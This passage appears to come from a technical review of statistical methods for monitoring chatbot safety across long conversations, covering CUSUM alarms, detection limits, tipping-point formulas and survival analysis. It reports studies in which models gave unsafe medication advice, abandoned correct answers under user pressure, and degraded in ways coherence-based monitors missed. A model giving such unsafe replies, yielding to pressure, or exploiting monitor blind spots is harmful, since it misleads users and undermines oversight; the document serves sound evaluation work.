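| 7.5 − score | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | **5.0** | 7.5 |

The alarm comes at turn 9, although no score so far is below 6. The total was last at zero at turn 5, which suggests that the change happened at turn 6. Resetting the total at zero prevents good early scores from offsetting later bad ones and hiding a decline.

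A lower threshold detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms. For independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of one point, the trade-off is approximately:

| Threshold h | Average turns to a false alarm | 50-turn conversations with a false alarm | Average turns to detect a one-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 33% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 336 | 13% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 930 | 5% | 10.4 |

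Even at the highest of these thresholds, a company with a million 50-turn conversations would get about 50,000 false alarms, and a user whose conversation had deteriorated would typically see ten more replies before the alarm.

Suppose each reply is labelled safe or unsafe, and the monitor is set to detect an increase in the failure rate from 5% to 50%. An unsafe reply then adds log(0.50/0.05), or 2.3, to the total, and a safe one subtracts 0.64. With a threshold of 4, two consecutive unsafe replies trigger the alarm. Where a single unsafe reply could cause serious harm, the company should act on that reply without waiting for evidence that the rate has changed.

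Carry-over increases false alarms, because one lapse lowers several scores in a row. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the average time to a false alarm at a threshold of 4 falls from 336 turns to a few dozen. Xie (2026) suggests in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that the relevant change in a chatbot is in the distribution of the next score given the conversation so far. To detect such a change, a monitor could predict each score from the previous ones and add up the prediction errors instead of the raw scores.

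Xie's article is a short discussion without experiments. It describes the general procedure of choosing a score, measuring how it normally behaves and setting a threshold that limits false alarms under normal conditions. It also lists possible causes of a shift other than the model, including the users, the documents a chatbot retrieves and the refusal rules. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and Xie suggests responses such as human review or suspending a feature.

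### Accuracy with and without earlier replies

In November 2026, Şenol tested whether such alarms could warn of a decline in language models' reasoning. He measured the accuracy of their answers but did not measure safety. His first study tested whether a model's own earlier replies make it less accurate. It used 48 arithmetic word problems, each split into four to nine pieces that the user revealed one per turn. Three models attempted every problem under two conditions, once with their earlier replies in the conversation and once with only the user's messages.

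| Model | Solved with earlier replies | Solved without them | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 | 21 (6 to 35) |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 10 (0 to 21) |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 | 29 (15 to 44) |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically significant. Across the three models, in 34 cases only the version without earlier replies succeeded, and in five cases only the version with them did. Mistral-7B often kept asking for more information after it had received the last piece.

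Şenol then looked for three possible warning signs before the final turn: consistency (whether repeated attempts gave the same answer), coherence (whether consecutive steps of reasoning contradicted each other) and stability (whether repeated attempts used similar wording). None predicted failure once the analysis accounted for the model, the turn, the amount of information revealed and the length of the text. Şenol could measure consistency in only 29 problems, so it could still be weakly associated with failure.

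A fourth measure counted how often the version with earlier replies was still asking for information when the other was ready to answer. This count predicted whether the gap would remain at the final turn with a score of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking only for a gap at the second-to-last turn scored 0.67, so the count was recording a problem that had already begun.

### A hundred turns of keeping track

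The second study used 100-turn dialogues in which the user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked one question per turn. A program calculated the correct answers. Each of three models completed 30 dialogues with the full history. It also completed them with only the current message and a correct summary of the situation so far, which the program supplied. Accuracy was:

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
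|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Harder questions don't explain the collapse. In dialogues where the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary. Among questions of equal difficulty in the same dialogue, accuracy was 12 percentage points lower in the second half than in the first. This difference understates the loss because most of the drop happened in the first 20 turns.

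Şenol held question difficulty fixed, but the number of past events that could affect an answer kept growing. The summary also shortened the text, removed the model's earlier replies and supplied the correct state, so the experiment can't show which of these changes preserved accuracy.

The possible warning signs hardly reacted. For GPT-4o-mini, the only model with repeated answers at every turn, the averages in the first and last stretches were:

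| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency rose between turns 6 and 15 while accuracy halved. A model that has lost track of a warehouse's stock can give the same wrong number every time, with internally consistent reasoning. Repeating the question therefore reveals uncertainty but not a mistake the model makes consistently.

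### Testing the alarms

Some of the dialogues became harder at preset turns, such as 34 or 51, so Şenol could check whether a monitor detected the change. He required an early-warning measure to trigger an alarm before accuracy itself did, avoid too many false alarms, and work across models. No measure met all three requirements.

With the full history, the initial collapse hid the scheduled changes, so Şenol also tested the dialogues with correct summaries, where accuracy was otherwise stable. A CUSUM on the average accuracy of the last 20 turns detected only 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B, even though it used information about which answers were correct that a deployed monitor would not have. A simple threshold on coherence detected 11 of the 18 changes for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues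 without a change.

The monitor's design caused part of the poor result. It had to collect 20 turns for its first average and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, six turns after some of the changes. Şenol later removed this delay by comparing individual scores with those from turns 1 to 30.

The faster version detected 13 to 15 of the 18 changes in accuracy, depending on the model. But a threshold that gave no false alarms in 12 unchanged GPT-4o-mini dialogues gave three in 12 for Llama-3 70B. Coherence detected only 5 to 8 of the changes. Both measures triggered an alarm in 14 dialogues, and coherence did so first in four of them. These results don't rule out early warnings, but coherence was too unreliable to provide them.

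### The smallest drop a monitor can detect

Even a good measure may fail because one conversation contains too little information. Şenol derived a limit for a monitor that averages n = mW correct/incorrect labels, taken from the last W turns of m conversations. The standard deviation of one label is σ0 = √(p0(1 − p0)) before the change, when the success rate is p0, and σ1 = √(p1(1 − p1)) after it, when the rate is p1. Dividing these by √n gives the standard deviation of the average.

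The monitor triggers an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. To limit false alarms to a probability α, the threshold must be z_α·σ0/√n below p0, where z_α is 1.645 for a 5% limit. To detect the change with probability β, the threshold must also be at least z_β·σ1/√n above p1, where z_β is 0.84 for 80%. (Many textbooks use β for the probability of missing a change.) The distance between p0 and p1 has to leave room for both margins, so the smallest detectable drop is:

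δ = (z_α·σ0 + z_β·σ1)/√(mW)

Since σ1 depends on the size of the drop, the analyst tries values until the two sides agree. For a success rate that starts at 80% and a window of 20 turns, the smallest detectable drops are:

| Conversations averaged | One look | 67 looks, turns 34 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The smallest drop that a monitor can reliably detect by checking a single conversation once is from 80% to 56%. Checking after every turn creates more chances for a false alarm, so the last column divides the 5% false-alarm limit among 67 checks and requires a larger drop. These figures assume that turns are independent. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the smallest drop that one check can reliably detect rises from 0.24 to about 0.41.

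The formula covers only a threshold on an average, so Şenol also simulated the detectors he had used. With a single conversation, they reached 80% detection within 33 turns only when accuracy fell by about 0.5, but the scheduled changes in his data were smaller, between 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging six conversations lowered the detectable drop to 0.2, and averaging 18 lowered it to 0.1.

Averaging the real dialogues six at a time detected all the scheduled changes in both Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. One of the four averages with no scheduled change produced a false alarm, but four are too few to measure the false-alarm rate.

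Averaging scores across conversations works best when behaviour changes at the same turn in all of them, as it did by design in Şenol's. If the turn varies, a monitor may not detect the change until it has happened in many conversations. A company could use average scores to detect that a model update has made conversations worse in general, but it would still need a separate alarm on each user's conversation to detect a change there.

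### From accuracy to safety

The size of the decline Şenol measured doesn't apply to safety behaviour. Tracking stock over 100 turns is a different task from refusing a dangerous request, and the models he tested were not the strongest available. He had to leave out Gemma 4 31B because even his hardest questions were too easy for it.

The limit on detection applies to safety labels, as it does to any yes/no label. Detection is harder in one respect for safety labels because failures are usually rare. Suppose 98% of a model's replies are safe and a monitor checks a single 20-turn window once. To keep false alarms below 5%, the alarm threshold must be at least three unsafe replies, because two or more occur by chance in 6% of windows. The share of safe replies must then fall to about 80% for the monitor to detect the change 80% of the time. The normal approximation behind Şenol's formula suggests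 that a fall to 86% is enough, so exact calculations are better when failures are rare.

The warning signs that failed for Şenol may also fail for safety behaviour, but this needs a separate test. A chatbot that has accepted a user's delusion could repeat the same harmful reply in calm, coherent language, and a monitor that looks for confused or unstable replies could miss it.

### When there is no normal stretch

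Every alarm compares new scores with a reference period in which behaviour was normal. A factory can run a machine for a day before monitoring begins, but a model's behaviour may start to deteriorate at turn 1 of a conversation. In Şenol's dialogues with full history, accuracy fell sharply before any detector could measure the normal level. For GPT-4o-mini, a monitor that used the first 20 turns as its reference would have set the normal level at 34% accuracy, although the model began at 61%.

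Şenol had planned to set the alarm thresholds using dialogues in which the questions never became harder, but accuracy collapsed in those dialogues too. In most configurations, no accuracy threshold kept false alarms within his 5% limit.

Salmani and Lewis's safety results show a similar pattern, with most of the decline in the first six turns. If the monitor used the first ten turns as its reference period, the baseline would include that decline, and the monitor would report a stable conversation because scores changed little afterwards. A longer reference period wouldn't help.

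One remedy is to take the reference from the opening replies of many other conversations. The monitor can then raise an alarm at turn 2 or 3. But a conversation that starts lower than usual will trigger the alarm even if it never changes, so the reference should come from conversations with the same kind of request. An unusual request from a real user may have no suitable comparison.

Another option is to ask the model the same question again without the conversation history and compare the two answers, using the replay design described earlier. This provides a new reference at every turn. Şenol recommends research on this method but did not test it as an alarm. Each check would need at least one extra reply, and some questions make no sense without the earlier messages.

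### A formula for tipping points

The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University published a formula in *Patterns* that might avoid the need for a reference period, because it uses the model's internal state instead of past scores. Live Science reported on it in October 2026 in *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. According to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), the formula was right in 18 of 19 cases across seven models.

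The formula goes back to Johnson and Huo (2025), *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, which concerns a switch within a single response. A language model represents text internally as vectors, or long lists of numbers. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results, so it tends to be larger when the vectors point in similar directions. Let A be the vector for the conversation so far, B the average for six examples of desirable answers and D the average for six undesirable ones. Leaving out a scaling constant, the number of desirable pieces of text before the switch is:

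n* = (A·B − A·D)/(B·D − B·B) × e^(A·B − B·B)

If A·D is greater than A·B, the formula predicts undesirable text immediately. Otherwise the model begins with desirable text, and each new piece makes the conversation more like B. If B·D is greater than B·B, each piece also moves the conversation towards D, until the output switches to undesirable text. If B·D is smaller than B·B, the output never switches.

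For example, let A be (0.4, −0.3), B (0.8, 0) and D (0.9, 0.5). Then A·B is 0.32, A·D is 0.21, B·D is 0.72 and B·B is 0.64. The fraction is (0.32 − 0.21)/(0.72 − 0.64), or 1.375, and multiplying it by e^(−0.32) gives 1.0, so the model produces one desirable piece before switching. These pieces are tokens (words or parts of words) or sentences within a reply, so the analyst has to recalculate the formula at every turn to follow a conversation.

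*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) also reports the figure of 18 out of 19. Johnson and Huo gave seven models three prompts each, including "Are vaccines dangerous?", and checked whether the formula correctly predicted an immediate or a delayed switch. It was right in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 after they excluded two close to the boundary. A prediction of "immediate" or "delayed" can be correct even if the value of n* is wrong, and none of these cases tested whether the formula predicts the turn at which a long conversation fails.

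Johnson and Huo compared the result with random guessing, which is a weak standard because most switches were immediate. An earlier version of the work, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), reports a better comparison for six of the models. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, while always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. If the formula's true success rate were 13 in 18, it would still get 16 or more right about 9% of the time.

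The test is also partly circular. The formula predicts an immediate switch if, after one generated token, the text is closer to D than to B by the dot product. Johnson and Huo used the same comparison to decide when a switch had occurred. As a more independent check, they had Claude classify whole sentences, and its labels agreed with the vectors in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation, such as "The Earth is not flat". But this check counted off-topic and garbled sentences as undesirable, along with harmful ones.

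The choice of models is another limitation. Six of the seven have between 124 million and 410 million parameters, and the seventh has 12 billion. They include GPT-2, which has no safety training. The evidence on commercial chatbots is indirect, because outsiders can't read their internal vectors. Johnson and Huo instead argue that patterns in published tests, such as rates of harmful answers that differ between topics, resemble what the formula implies.

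Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from the logs that Moore and colleagues had collected. The more undesirable content a conversation already contained, the more likely the next reply was to be undesirable (odds ratio 4.73). The number of earlier turns made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.04, interval 0.92 to 1.17). They take this as confirmation of their theory and as evidence against explanations based on conversation length.

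However, their regression used labels for the messages and did not calculate the formula. Lasting differences between conversations could produce the same result without any carry-over, as they could in the study by Simhi and colleagues. Adjusting for past undesirable content can also hide an effect of length, since a long conversation may become riskier because such content builds up. A separate test, which shuffled labels within each conversation, showed that undesirable replies cluster in time, but either carry-over or a change of subject could explain this.

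A developer who can read a model's vectors could calculate A·D − A·B at every turn with little computation and use it as the score in a CUSUM. To show that this works, a study would have to test it on long conversations with current chat models, count the false alarms and compare it with a judge that reads only the text. Xie recommends building monitors on the visible record first, because internal measurements differ between models and are often unavailable.

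Johnson and Huo showed that GPT-2's answers about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm could switch between desirable and undesirable depending on what they had already asked it about the shape of the Earth. Testers who put several questions into one conversation should therefore randomise the order, whether or not they use the formula. Otherwise, a change that appears at turn 5 may be due to the question at turn 4.

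## Time to first failure, and recovery

Some harms can result from a single unsafe reply. A user who has received instructions for a weapon keeps them, even if the chatbot refuses every later request. For such harms, a safety team needs to know how many conversations reach a given turn without an unsafe reply, and when the first unsafe reply tends to occur. Medical researchers use survival analysis to answer the same questions about death or relapse.

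The basic quantity is the hazard, h(t), which is the probability of a first unsafe reply at turn t among conversations that have had none so far. To get through turn t without a failure, a conversation must avoid one at every turn up to then, so the share that does so is:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With hazards of 10%, 5% and 5%, for example, 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81%, of conversations get through three turns.

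Some conversations end before any failure because the user leaves or the test stops. Statisticians call these conversations censored. If one ends safely after turn 5, counting it as a success overstates safety, since it might have failed at turn 6, but leaving it out discards the data from five safe turns.

### Ten conversations

In 1958 Kaplan and Meier published the standard way to use such partial records. The hazard at each turn is the number of first failures divided by the number of conversations still running without one. Suppose a tester plans ten conversations of eight turns. Five have a first unsafe reply, at turns 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6. Three end early without one, after turns 3, 5 and 5, and the other two complete all eight turns without one.

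| Turn | Still running without a failure | First failures | Ended safely after this turn | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 22% | 70% |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 17% | 58% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 58% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 39% |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 39% |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 39% |

The estimated failure rate over eight turns is 61%. Treating the three conversations that ended early as safe would give 50%, and leaving them out would give 71%. The median time to first failure is turn 6, where survival first drops below 50%. The survival column adds up to 4.6, which is the average number of safe replies before the first failure, out of a maximum of eight. This average, called the restricted mean survival time, is useful when fewer than half the conversations fail and there is no median.

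Only three conversations were left at turn 6, so a single failure cut the survival curve by a third, and its final value of 39% has a standard error of 19 percentage points. The method also assumes that conversations that ended early would have failed at the same rate as the rest, which is unlikely if a content filter stopped them. False flags by the judge make first failures appear too early in the curve.

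A full survival curve can reveal differences that a short test misses. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tested how well models follow accumulating instructions over up to 50 turns. MiniMax-M2 initially kept up with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, so a ten-turn test would have placed it among the best models. Its survival fell sharply after turn 10, however, and matched that of weaker models by turn 15. The curve averages over many conversations, so a smooth decline doesn't show that individual conversations declined gradually.

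In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used Kaplan–Meier curves to evaluate a training method for models that read images and text. The method trains a model against a simulated attacker that adapts to its replies. They estimated that 71% of dialogues would last ten turns without a failure after training, compared with 4% before. Their judge scored replies from −3 to 3, and any score below 2 counted as a failure, including bare refusals, which score 0 or 1 although they give the attacker nothing. Counting only negative scores as failures changes the figures to 80% and 9%, so the method's advantage doesn't depend on the threshold.

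Checking only the last reply would again have missed most of the dialogues with unsafe replies. After training, the smaller of the two models gave an unsafe last reply in only 2.6% of dialogues, but 32% contained an unsafe reply somewhere.

### A regression for the hazard

To estimate how the hazard depends on the scenario or a safety instruction, the tester makes a table with one row for every turn up to and including the first failure. Logistic regression then gives the discrete-time hazard model:

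log(h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t))) = α_t + β·x_i(t)

Here α_t sets the hazard at each turn and x_i(t) holds the predictors. The ten conversations above provide 44 rows, five of them failures. Without predictors, the regression gives the same hazards as the Kaplan–Meier table. (Turns without any failures need grouping with their neighbours, because the log-odds of a zero hazard are minus infinity.)

The hazard model has the same form as a logistic growth curve, and replacing α_t with β0 + β1·t gives the same straight line. But a growth curve uses every turn and describes how common unsafe replies are, whereas the hazard model drops all turns after the first failure. If the model describes the hazard correctly, rows from the same conversation need no correction for dependence, because each row is already conditional on the earlier turns being safe. The tester should still cluster by scenario.

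*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) fitted this model to 84,540 runs of a task based on the Stanford marshmallow experiment. At each of 20 steps, a language model could wait for a larger reward or eat its marshmallow, which ended the run. The task measures whether a model sticks to a course of action, not whether it is safe. The marshmallow was eaten at the first step in about 6% of runs and by the last step in about 17%, so the average hazard after the first step was below 1% per step. Asking a model to play a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of eating at any given step by 8.65. Requiring it to question itself before acting raised the odds by 10%.

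The regression assumed that hazard followed the same pattern over time in all eight models, with a higher or lower level for each model. In the survival curves, however, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start, and Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral had both an early and a late peak. Capturing these differences requires a separate α_t for each model.

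Bogdanov and colleagues also report a median time to eating of about 17 steps among the runs that failed, which can't be right. Their average over all runs is 16.5 steps, and 82% of runs lasted to the end, so the failed runs must have averaged five steps at most.

### The claim that drift protects

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) used survival analysis to study whether language models abandon correct answers under pressure. Nine models were asked questions from 39 subjects. When a model answered correctly at first, the user challenged the answer up to eight times, with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to be an expert. The first wrong answer counted as the failure. The data contain 36,951 turns.

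Li and colleagues measured how much the user's messages changed in meaning by converting each message into a vector and calculating its distance from the previous one. Cumulative drift is the sum of these distances so far. They report that a large jump between consecutive messages is "catastrophic", while cumulative drift is "highly protective". They suggest that models adapt to a conversation that keeps changing.

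One study compared three kinds of survival model. The Cox model, h(t) = h0(t) × e^(β·x(t)), lets the baseline hazard h0 take any shape but assumes that a predictor multiplies it by the same factor, the hazard ratio, at every turn. An accelerated failure time (AFT) model assumes that a predictor stretches or shrinks the time to failure. A random survival forest combines many decision trees and makes neither assumption. Concordance, the usual measure of such predictions, is the share of pairs of conversations in which the model correctly predicts which one fails first, so random guessing scores 0.5. The best AFT models reached 0.874, the best Cox model 0.868 and the forest 0.845.

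The Cox model's assumption of proportional hazards failed a statistical check for jumps between messages (p = 0.032 and 0.021 in two versions), but not for cumulative drift. Li and colleagues conclude that the risk of failure accelerates during a conversation, and that AFT models did better because they can capture this. Neither conclusion follows, because the check shows only that a hazard ratio changes over time, and a Cox model's baseline hazard can already rise or fall freely. The Weibull, one of the two AFT models that tied for first place, also assumes proportional hazards. Its hazard is k·t^(k−1)·e^(−kβx), so a fixed predictor multiplies it by the same factor at every turn.

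The Cox models' predictions were also less accurate than giving every conversation a 50% chance of survival. Their average squared error was 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the 50% guess. The most likely explanation is a mistake in calculating the predictions.

The claim about cumulative drift has a more basic problem: a running sum can only grow, so longer conversations accumulate more drift. The AFT models use one summary of drift for each conversation, and the paper doesn't explain how it was calculated. Suppose it is the total at the end, each challenge adds 0.5, and drift has no effect on failure. A conversation that fails at the second challenge then has a total of 1, and one that survives all eight has a total of 4. Drift would appear to protect against failure, and would predict the order of failure perfectly. This dependence on conversation length could account for part of the 0.874.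 Testing on held-out conversations, as Li and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal the problem, because their drift totals would depend on length too.

The Cox models are less exposed, because they use drift only up to the current turn and compare conversations of the same length so far. But looking only at surviving conversations can still make drift look protective. In a hypothetical example, half the conversations are fragile, with a 20% risk of failure after a mild challenge and 60% after a harsh one. The other half are robust, with risks of 1% and 3%. Among conversations that survive a mild first challenge, 45% are fragile, compared with 29% of those that survive a harsh one. If both groups then face a mild challenge, 9.5% of the first group fail and 6.5% of the second. The harsh challenge appears to have made the model stronger only because it removed more of the fragile conversations.

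If large jumps really are dangerous, cumulative drift would look protective for the same reason. One of the paper's Cox models includes a term for lasting differences between conversations, but the published hazard ratios for drift, 0.2 to 0.8, come from a model without that term.

Drift may also be a proxy for the type of challenge, which is not among the listed predictors. The user's challenges come from eight fixed templates, so the distance between two challenges depends mainly on which templates they use. A large jump could therefore be risky because it tends to lead to a persuasive template.

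The paper reports the opposite result elsewhere. High-risk conversations, defined as the quarter with the most cumulative drift, had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk ones. A tester could settle the question by randomly assigning conversations to message sequences with more or less drift, keeping the types of challenge the same, and comparing survival from the first challenge.

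### Why the hazard falls when nothing improves

The removal of fragile conversations also changes the overall hazard. Suppose half of all conversations have a constant 20% risk of a first failure at each turn, and the other half a constant 2%:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining conversations with the 20% risk | 50% | 31% | 14% | 2% |
| Overall hazard | 11% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 2.4% |

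The overall hazard falls by more than half in ten turns, although no individual conversation becomes safer. A developer would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model settles down after a difficult start.

This happens even among very similar subjects. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* notes that genetically identical laboratory animals kept in the same conditions still age differently, which slows the rise in the group's hazard. Conversations from one scenario and one model can also differ after the first few replies. The marshmallow runs, which combined eight models and 64 sets of instructions, had an early spike in failures followed by a low hazard. Some combinations may have failed at once, leaving those that were less likely to fail.

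Selection can also make an effective safety measure appear to wear off. Suppose an instruction halves every conversation's risk at every turn, in the same two kinds of conversation. The hazard with the instruction, divided by the hazard without it, is 0.50 at turn 1, 0.82 at turn 10 and 0.96 at turn 15. The ratio rises because more of the fragile conversations remain in the group with the instruction, even though the instruction still halves each one's risk. According to *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Hernán drew attention to this bias in medical trials in 2010 and argued that it could eventually make a harmful treatment look beneficial.

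Random assignment doesn't prevent the bias because, as *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains, it makes the groups comparable at the start but not among the survivors. Survival curves avoid the problem because they include every conversation from turn 1. In the example, 53% of conversations with the instruction get through 15 turns without a failure, compared with 39% of those without it. A tester should report that difference alongside any hazard ratio.

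### Frailty models

Statisticians call a lasting, unmeasured difference in risk "frailty", and a frailty model estimates how much of it there is:

h_i(t) = z_i·h0(t)

Each conversation's frailty, z, multiplies a shared baseline hazard, h0. A conversation with a z of 2 has twice the baseline hazard at every turn. The analyst usually assumes that z follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and estimates its variance, θ. If time is continuous and each conversation's own hazard is constant, the overall hazard at time t is h0/(1 + θ·h0·t). With an h0 of 0.11 and a θ of 1, the overall hazard falls to about 0.05 after ten turns.

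*Individual participant data meta-analysis of intervention studies with time-to-event outcomes* describes frailty as a random intercept in the hazard. It adds that assuming a normal distribution for the logarithm of the frailty makes the model similar to a generalised linear mixed model. In the discrete-time regression, the analyst adds the random intercept u0i, as in a logistic growth curve. Conversations from the same scenario can also share a frailty, which accounts for some opening requests being harder to handle safely.

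However, a conversation has only one first failure, which gives little information about its frailty. A falling overall hazard can be explained equally well by a mixture of conversations with different constant risks or by a risk that falls in every conversation. The choice between these explanations then depends largely on the assumed distribution of z. Frailties shared within a scenario are easier to estimate because each scenario provides many conversations.

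A tester can get better evidence by taking the conversations that were still safe after ten turns, returning to an early point such as the end of turn 2, and generating many new continuations from there. If these fail less often at turn 3 than continuations of other conversations, the survivors were already safer at that point. If they fail equally often, the early text didn't make the survivors safer, and the later fall in the hazard needs another explanation.

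### Recovery and repeated lapses

First-failure analysis treats a conversation with one lapse at turn 3 the same as one that is unsafe from turn 3 to turn 50. A multi-state model also uses the turns after the first failure. The simplest is a two-state chain of the kind Simhi and colleagues used, with a probability f of moving from safe to unsafe on each turn and a probability r of moving back. If these probabilities are constant, the share of unsafe replies in a long conversation approaches f/(f + r), and a lapse lasts 1/r turns on average.

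Two chatbots can have the same long-run rate of unsafe replies but differ in how many users they expose to harm and for how long. In an invented example, one chatbot has an f of 5% and an r of 20%, and another has an f of 1% and an r of 4%. Both settle at 20% unsafe replies. If they start in the safe state, 92% of the first chatbot's conversations contain an unsafe reply within 50 turns, and its lapses last five turns on average. For the second chatbot, the figures are 39% and 25 turns.

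The model can have more states, such as partly unsafe replies or the end of the conversation, and its transition probabilities can depend on the turn or on predictors. We can estimate each probability with a logistic regression like the one for the hazard, fitted only to turns that follow the state where the transition starts.

### Requests for medication over three turns

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) has data that suit this kind of analysis. It tests eight models on 500 physician-reviewed, three-turn scenarios about serious illness. In the first message, the user describes a problem, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice. The next two messages pursue the same goal in other ways, for example by presenting the question as educational. The user's wording doesn't depend on the model's replies.

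GPT-4o labelled the replies in all 4,000 conversations as safe, "leaky" (relevant information about medication, but no usable advice) or unsafe. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at turn 1 to 63.0% at turn 2, then fell to 53.1% at turn 3. By then, 71.6% of conversations had contained at least one unsafe reply. These figures are probably slightly low, because in 400 conversations that two physicians also labelled, the physicians found an unsafe reply in 70.5% and GPT-4o in 66.0%.

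Jamil and Schmitt published the count of every possible sequence of labels, which lets a reader calculate the hazard of a first unsafe reply. It was 26.4% at turn 1, 53.8% at turn 2 and 16.5% at turn 3. Part of the drop at turn 3 is due to selection. Grok 4.3 and the two Claude models made up 37.5% of the conversations at the start but 61% of those without an unsafe reply before turn 3, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 12.5% to 3%. With the turn 2 mix of models, the hazard at turn 3 would have been 25%.

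Selection among models therefore explains less than a quarter of the drop. The hazard fell between turns 2 and 3 for every model, from 22% to 4% for Grok 4.3 and from 89% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Selection among scenarios may explain some of the fall within each model, because the requests most likely to draw out advice had already done so before turn 3.

The same counts give the transition probabilities:

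| From | To safe | To leaky | To unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe at turn 1 | 37% | 9% | 54% |
| Unsafe at turn 1 | 8% | 4% | 89% |
| Safe at turn 2 | 77% | 10% | 12% |
| Leaky at turn 2 | 41% | 23% | 37% |
| Unsafe at turn 2 | 20% | 6% | 74% |

Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at turn 2, 495 returned to safe and 156 to leaky. Another 252 moved the other way, from safe or leaky to unsafe. The fall in the unsafe share from 63.0% to 53.1% is the net result, so it understates how many conversations changed.

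Recovery differed greatly between models. After an unsafe reply at turn 2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a safe reply at turn 3 in 52% of cases, while Llama 4 Maverick did so in 4%. Time to first failure can't show this difference. But as Jamil and Schmitt point out, a later refusal doesn't undo advice the user has already read, so evaluations should report the recovery rate as well as the share of conversations with any unsafe reply.

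In these data, the chance of recovery depends on earlier replies as well as the current one, which violates the assumption of a simple multi-state model that only the current state affects the next. Among conversations that were unsafe at turn 2, 26% returned to safe if the first reply had been safe, compared with 9% if it had been unsafe. The gap appears in all eight models, so differences between models can't explain it. It could mean that a longer lapse is harder to end, or that some scenarios draw unsafe replies at every turn.

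Jamil and Schmitt suggest giving every model the same safe first reply. Adding a branch with an unsafe one would show how much the first reply affects recovery.

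## How many conversations, turns and scenarios a study needs

The right number of scenarios, conversations per scenario and turns per conversation depends on the question the study is meant to answer. Thirty conversations of 20 turns may be enough to show that a model's safety scores fall on average. Measuring the length of lapses requires longer conversations, and ruling out a rare failure requires hundreds of conversations.

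### An average trend

Suppose each conversation has its own straight-line slope, and the tester wants to know whether the average slope differs from zero. The fitted slopes differ for two reasons: some conversations really do decline faster than others, and random noise in the scores tilts the fitted lines. With N conversations of T turns each, the variance of the average slope is:

(τ² + 12σ²/(T³ − T))/N

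Here τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and T is the number of turns. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the average decline must be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 + 0.84). The number of conversations needed is therefore 7.85 × (τ² + 12σ²/(T³ − T)), divided by the square of the average decline.

As an example, take a decline of 0.05 points per turn, or one point every 20 turns, with σ = 1.5 and τ = 0.05:

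| Turns | τ² | Noise term | Conversations needed | Replies to score | Conversations after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0273 | 94 | 940 | 173 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.0034 | 19 | 380 | 36 |
| 50 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 9 | 450 | 12 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 turns cuts the noise term to an eighth. By 50 turns the noise term is close to zero, leaving τ², which only more conversations can average out. The tester would need eight conversations even if each were endless. The design with the fewest replies to score is 11 conversations of 30 turns, or 330 replies.

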